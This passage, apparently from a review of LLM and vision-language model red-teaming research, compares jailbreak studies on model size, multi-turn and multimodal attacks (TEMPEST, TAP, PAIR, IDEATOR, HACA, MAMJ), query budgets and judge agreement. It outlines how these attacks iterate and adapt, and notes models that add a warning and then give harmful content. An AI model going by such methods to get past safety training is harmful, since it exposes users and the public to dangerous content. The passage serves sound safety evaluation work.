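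*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a text-only study, found a clearer trend in one family, where larger models were again less safe. It generated new harmful prompts from a public record of AI incidents because models scored so highly on fixed safety tests that the scores barely separated them. On about 1,770 new prompts, Gemma 3 responded safely 93.8% of the time at 1B and 85.5% at 27B, whereas the same two models scored 93.3% and 92.2% on the fixed tests. When a second safety model rescored the replies, no model in the study moved more than two places in the ranking, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge.

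The 8.3-point gap may not measure the effect of size. Deniz and colleagues kept prompts partly because models disagreed on them, which tends to widen the gaps between models. The 27B model also answered more of the harmless questions that sound risky (99.7% against 96.3%), so it may refuse less of everything. When the team read replies to a separate set of red-teaming prompts, they found that the larger model often wrote an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. Size did not predict safety across model families. The worst and best models in the main comparison were both large, with Llama 3.3 70B safe on 51.7% of prompts and a 120B GPT model on 99.4%.

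### Model size under a multi-turn attack

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) is a text-only study that covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 12 billion to one trillion parameters, and used a repeated attack. In TEMPEST, one language model holds several conversations with the victim model about the same harmful request, in up to six branches of up to five turns. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10. The attack drops conversations that score poorly, continues the promising ones, and stops when a reply scores 10. Young ran it on 100 requests per model. The last column of the table gives the average number of queries per request, which is the total each victim received divided by 100.

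| Victim | Parameters (active at a time) | Success rate, % | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B (all) | 100 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21B (3.6B) | 78 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B (5.1B) | 73 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230B (10B) | 55 | 42.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357B (32B) | 99 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B (37B) | 99 | 7.2 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671B (37B) | 96 | 33.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B (41B) | 100 | 1.2 |
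| Kimi K2 | 1T (32B) | 97 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1T (32B) | 42 | 28.0 |

The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on the smallest model and on one of the two largest. Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between size and success rate (p = 0.74) and concludes that scale does not predict robustness. The rates in the table give a correlation of about −0.08, or about +0.2 without Kimi K2 Thinking. All of these are close to zero, but with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend.

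Size and vendor also vary together in this sample. The ten models come from eight companies, and only OpenAI contributed two sizes of the same family. Those two, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, differ by five requests out of 100 and took almost the same number of queries, so the one fair comparison shows no sign of a size effect. The three models with the fewest active parameters are among the four that resisted most, which would be surprising if scale protected models. Differences in how companies train their models to refuse are a likelier explanation.

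The largest contrast is between two models of the same size. Attacks succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Young attributes the gap to switching on a reasoning mode in an otherwise identical model, but the study lists them as separate models, and part of the gap may come from any differences in training. There is only one such pair, and Young notes that attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might remove the benefit.

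TEMPEST also used unequal numbers of queries on different models. A failed attack should use up the whole query budget, but Kimi K2 Thinking received only 2,804 queries in total. Attacks on it failed for 58 requests, so it received at most 48 queries per failed request, while GPT-OSS 20B received 80 per request on average. TEMPEST abandons conversations that score badly, so it probably gave up sooner on Kimi K2 Thinking, which refused most firmly. A more persistent attacker might narrow the gap between that model's 42% and GPT-OSS 20B's 78%. Unequal effort doesn't explain the gap between the two Kimi models, because attacks on the standard version succeeded with fewer queries than the reasoning version received.

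The judging is a weaker point of the study. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the models attacked. Young had Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, judge a sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.537, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In 74 of the disagreements only DeepSeek labeled the conversation harmful, and in 32 only Llama Guard did. If Llama Guard's labels are correct, the success rates are about eight points too high on average. An error of that size could reorder the six models with success rates between 96% and 100%, but it couldn't produce a 55-point gap.

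### How much the first attempt yields

To measure what repetition adds, a tester has to run single and repeated attacks on the same model with the same requests and judge. Franco (2026) did this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The study is text-only, and without parameter counts for the models, it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

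The test used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. TAP searches a tree of rewritten prompts in up to three steps, guided by the target model's replies. PAIR rewrites a prompt for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. PAP rewords the request persuasively and sends it once, and h4rm3l applies fixed disguises such as encodings. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

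| Attack | Uses the victim's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | yes | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | yes | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
| PAP | no | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| h4rm3l | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | not run |

The benefit of repeated attempts varied widely between models. Tree search succeeded 12 times as often as a single persuasive prompt against Fable 5, but only 1.15 times as often against Fable 5.1. Franco at one point calls the single prompt the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but the table shows 685 successes for tree search and 597 for the single prompt. More attempts did not always help. PAIR, which can send up to 96 prompts per request, did no better overall than the three-step tree search, although PAIR covered fewer categories of harm.

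The first step of the tree search produced just over half of its successes, with 247 of 477 (52%) against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 (54%) against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the 393 and 685 successes in the main table, and the study doesn't explain the difference. If every request were equally hard and every step equally productive, the first of three steps would produce only about a third of the successes. The higher share suggests that some requests are easy to get through and others are very hard, which is closer to imaginary model C than to B. Still, a tester who stopped after the first step would have reported only about half the vulnerability.

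The three models also differ much more in how they handle one well-worded request than in how they withstand repeated attempts. Fable 5.1 was 18 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 to the single persuasive prompt, but only 1.7 times as vulnerable to tree search. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks. Among prompts the models answered, tree search succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, while the single prompt succeeded on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, respectively.

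Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and used a newer attacker model, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. A stronger attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rates even if the model itself were no weaker. Franco has not rerun Fable 5 with the new attacker, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Results from a broader survey also suggest that adapting to the target model matters more than sending more messages. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 published attacks, some using text and some images, against 20 models. Fixed prompts often succeeded less than 20% of the time on the most resistant models, while the best adaptive attacks exceeded 90% even on advanced ones. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, the RedQueen attack succeeded in 1.5% of attempts and X-Teaming in 90.5%. Both attacks run over several turns, so using several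 turns can't by itself explain the difference.

The survey also ranks 20 models by their average attack success rate, from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models are more robust. But the average is a poor guide to risk, because adding ten weak attacks would lower every model's average without making any model safer.

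### Pictures that an attacker model composes

*IDEATOR*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, presents a multimodal version of the iterative attack in which one VLM acts as the attacker. The attacker writes a text prompt and an image description, an image generator produces the image, and the victim model receives the prompt and the image. The attacker then reads the reply and tries again, in up to seven streams of three rounds, or 21 queries per request.

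IDEATOR got harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 on 94% of 100 harmful requests, using an average of 5.34 queries, compared with 35% with no attack. Wang and colleagues checked the replies by hand, which few studies do. IDEATOR did as well as the strongest white-box jailbreak in the comparison. The finished prompts also worked on other VLMs without further refinement, raising the success rate from 7% to 82% on LLaVA, from 12% to 88% on InstructBLIP and from 16% to 75% on Chameleon. Other models can also interpret the meaning of pictures of this kind, whereas the optimized image jailbreaks mostly fail on unfamiliar models.

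Later methods reached higher rates with fewer queries. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HACA, in which a language model chooses and combines several published tactics for the text and the picture before it sends anything. The test used 350 requests and a limit of 10 queries.

| Victim | HACA: queries / success rate | IDEATOR: queries / success rate |
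|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.72 / 99.1% | 3.15 / 81.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.90 / 97.7% | 3.82 / 64.6% |

IDEATOR's published average of 3.82 queries on GPT-5 can't include every failed request at the full ten queries. It failed on 35.4% of requests, so those failures alone would contribute 3.5 queries to the average, and the successes, at one query or more each, would raise it to at least 4.2. The published averages therefore probably cover successful attacks only. If so, and if failures used all ten queries, IDEATOR needed about 6 queries per request on GPT-5 and HACA about 2. Per successful attack, the figures are about 9 and 2, so HACA's advantage would be larger than the published one. Some of it may come from the models that wrote the prompts rather than the method, since HACA used DeepSeek and IDEATOR used GPT-4.1.

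A high success rate for a multimodal red-teaming method may mostly reflect weaknesses in the language model's safety training, and it is unclear how much it reveals about vision. Zhao and colleagues ran HACA on GPT-5 with 50 requests about illegal activities. Using only its text tactics, HACA succeeded on 94% of the requests, with an average of 2.42 queries. Using only its picture tactics, it succeeded on 24%, with an average of 8.70 queries. Using both, it succeeded on 100%.

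### Tokens and the cost of training an attacker

Query counts leave out the attacker's own computation, which makes up most of the total when the attacker composes pictures. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, estimated that generating one picture takes as much computation as running about 700,000 tokens through a 6-billion-parameter language model. The victim model processes only about 2,000 tokens, including its answer. Even a much larger victim would hardly change the total, so attacking a large model here takes nearly the same computation as attacking a small one, as it does with transferred images.

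MAMJ improves the attacker instead of each attack. It first refines the attacker's written instructions by analysing failures, then trains the attacker's weights with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks on GPT-4o. The trained attacker takes two rounds per request, while IDEATOR takes three. On the 1,680 requests of MM-SafetyBench, MAMJ succeeded on 82.0% with GPT-4o, 79.3% with Gemini 3 Pro and 83.0% with Seed 2.0, without retraining for the last two. IDEATOR, using the same attacker model before MAMJ's training, reached 61.9%, 56.7% and 62.9%. VisCo used four rounds and reached 54.2% on GPT-4o. Methods with more rounds had lower success rates here because the methods differ in how well they use each round.

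Counted in equivalent tokens, IDEATOR uses 2.13 million per request and MAMJ 1.42 million, plus 6.34 billion for training. The totals match when the number of requests is

N = 6,340,000,000 / 713,000 ≈ 8,900

where 713,000 is the saving per request before rounding. The figure is easy to understand in pictures. Training took about 8,800 of them, and the trained attacker saves one per request. Over the team's full set of 11,760 attacks, MAMJ came out 8.1% cheaper, training included.

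Whether that saving matters depends on the tester's purpose. Training the attacker to test a single model on 1,680 requests would take about 8.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.6 billion for IDEATOR. Counting only successful attacks favors MAMJ because of its higher success rate, and at the GPT-4o rates it breaks even after about 4,500 requests. As with SPARK, anyone who can download the trained attacker can skip the training. Cui and colleagues also ran every attack to its last round, even after a success. In practice, a tester would stop at the first success, which would reduce token use for both methods and probably shift the break-even point.

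### Comparing models at equal budgets

HACA's test set includes attacks with very different budgets, so it shows what happens when models are compared using only one of them. FigStep sends a fixed type of picture with the request written in it and does not use the reply. IDEATOR and HACA could send up to ten queries. The table gives success rates in percent on a 7B LLaVA-1.6, on GPT-5, and on VLGuard, a 7B LLaVA-1.5 with extra safety training.

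| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 7B | VLGuard 7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 83.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| IDEATOR | 90.3 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| HACA | 99.7 | 83.1 | 97.7 |

GPT-5 looks about 15 times as safe as LLaVA under FigStep, but under HACA their attack success rates differ by two percentage points. Comparing GPT-5 under FigStep with LLaVA under HACA would show a gap of 94 points, nearly all of it due to the attack. Unequal attack budgets can also hide a difference between models. VLGuard, a small model with extra safety training, looks similar to GPT-5 under FigStep, but under the strongest attack it resisted 17% of requests and GPT-5 resisted 2%.

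The same error is easy to make when comparing studies. As the imaginary model A shows, a 5% success rate after one prompt and a 60% rate after 20 queries may describe the same model, so comparing one company's single-prompt figure with another's repeated-attack figure doesn't show which model is safer. Even with the same query limit, the effort spent on each model may not be equal, because attacks like TEMPEST stop early on models they seem unlikely to break.

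Very large query budgets can make success rates too similar to rank models. In Young's study, attacks succeeded on at least 96% of requests for six of the ten models, but the number of queries needed still differed, with about one per request for Mistral Large 3 and about 33 for Cogito 2.1. Testers can show differences in both success rate and queries needed by using the same attacker for every model and reporting the success rate after one query, five, twenty and so on.

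The judge also has to be the same, because each extra attempt gives a lenient judge another chance to call a harmless reply harmful. In Franco's test of PAIR on Opus 4.8, a panel of five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that a faster automatic scorer had flagged during the attack. The confirmed success rate was 7.7% of requests, so the study would have reported a rate near 49% if it had relied on the scorer alone.
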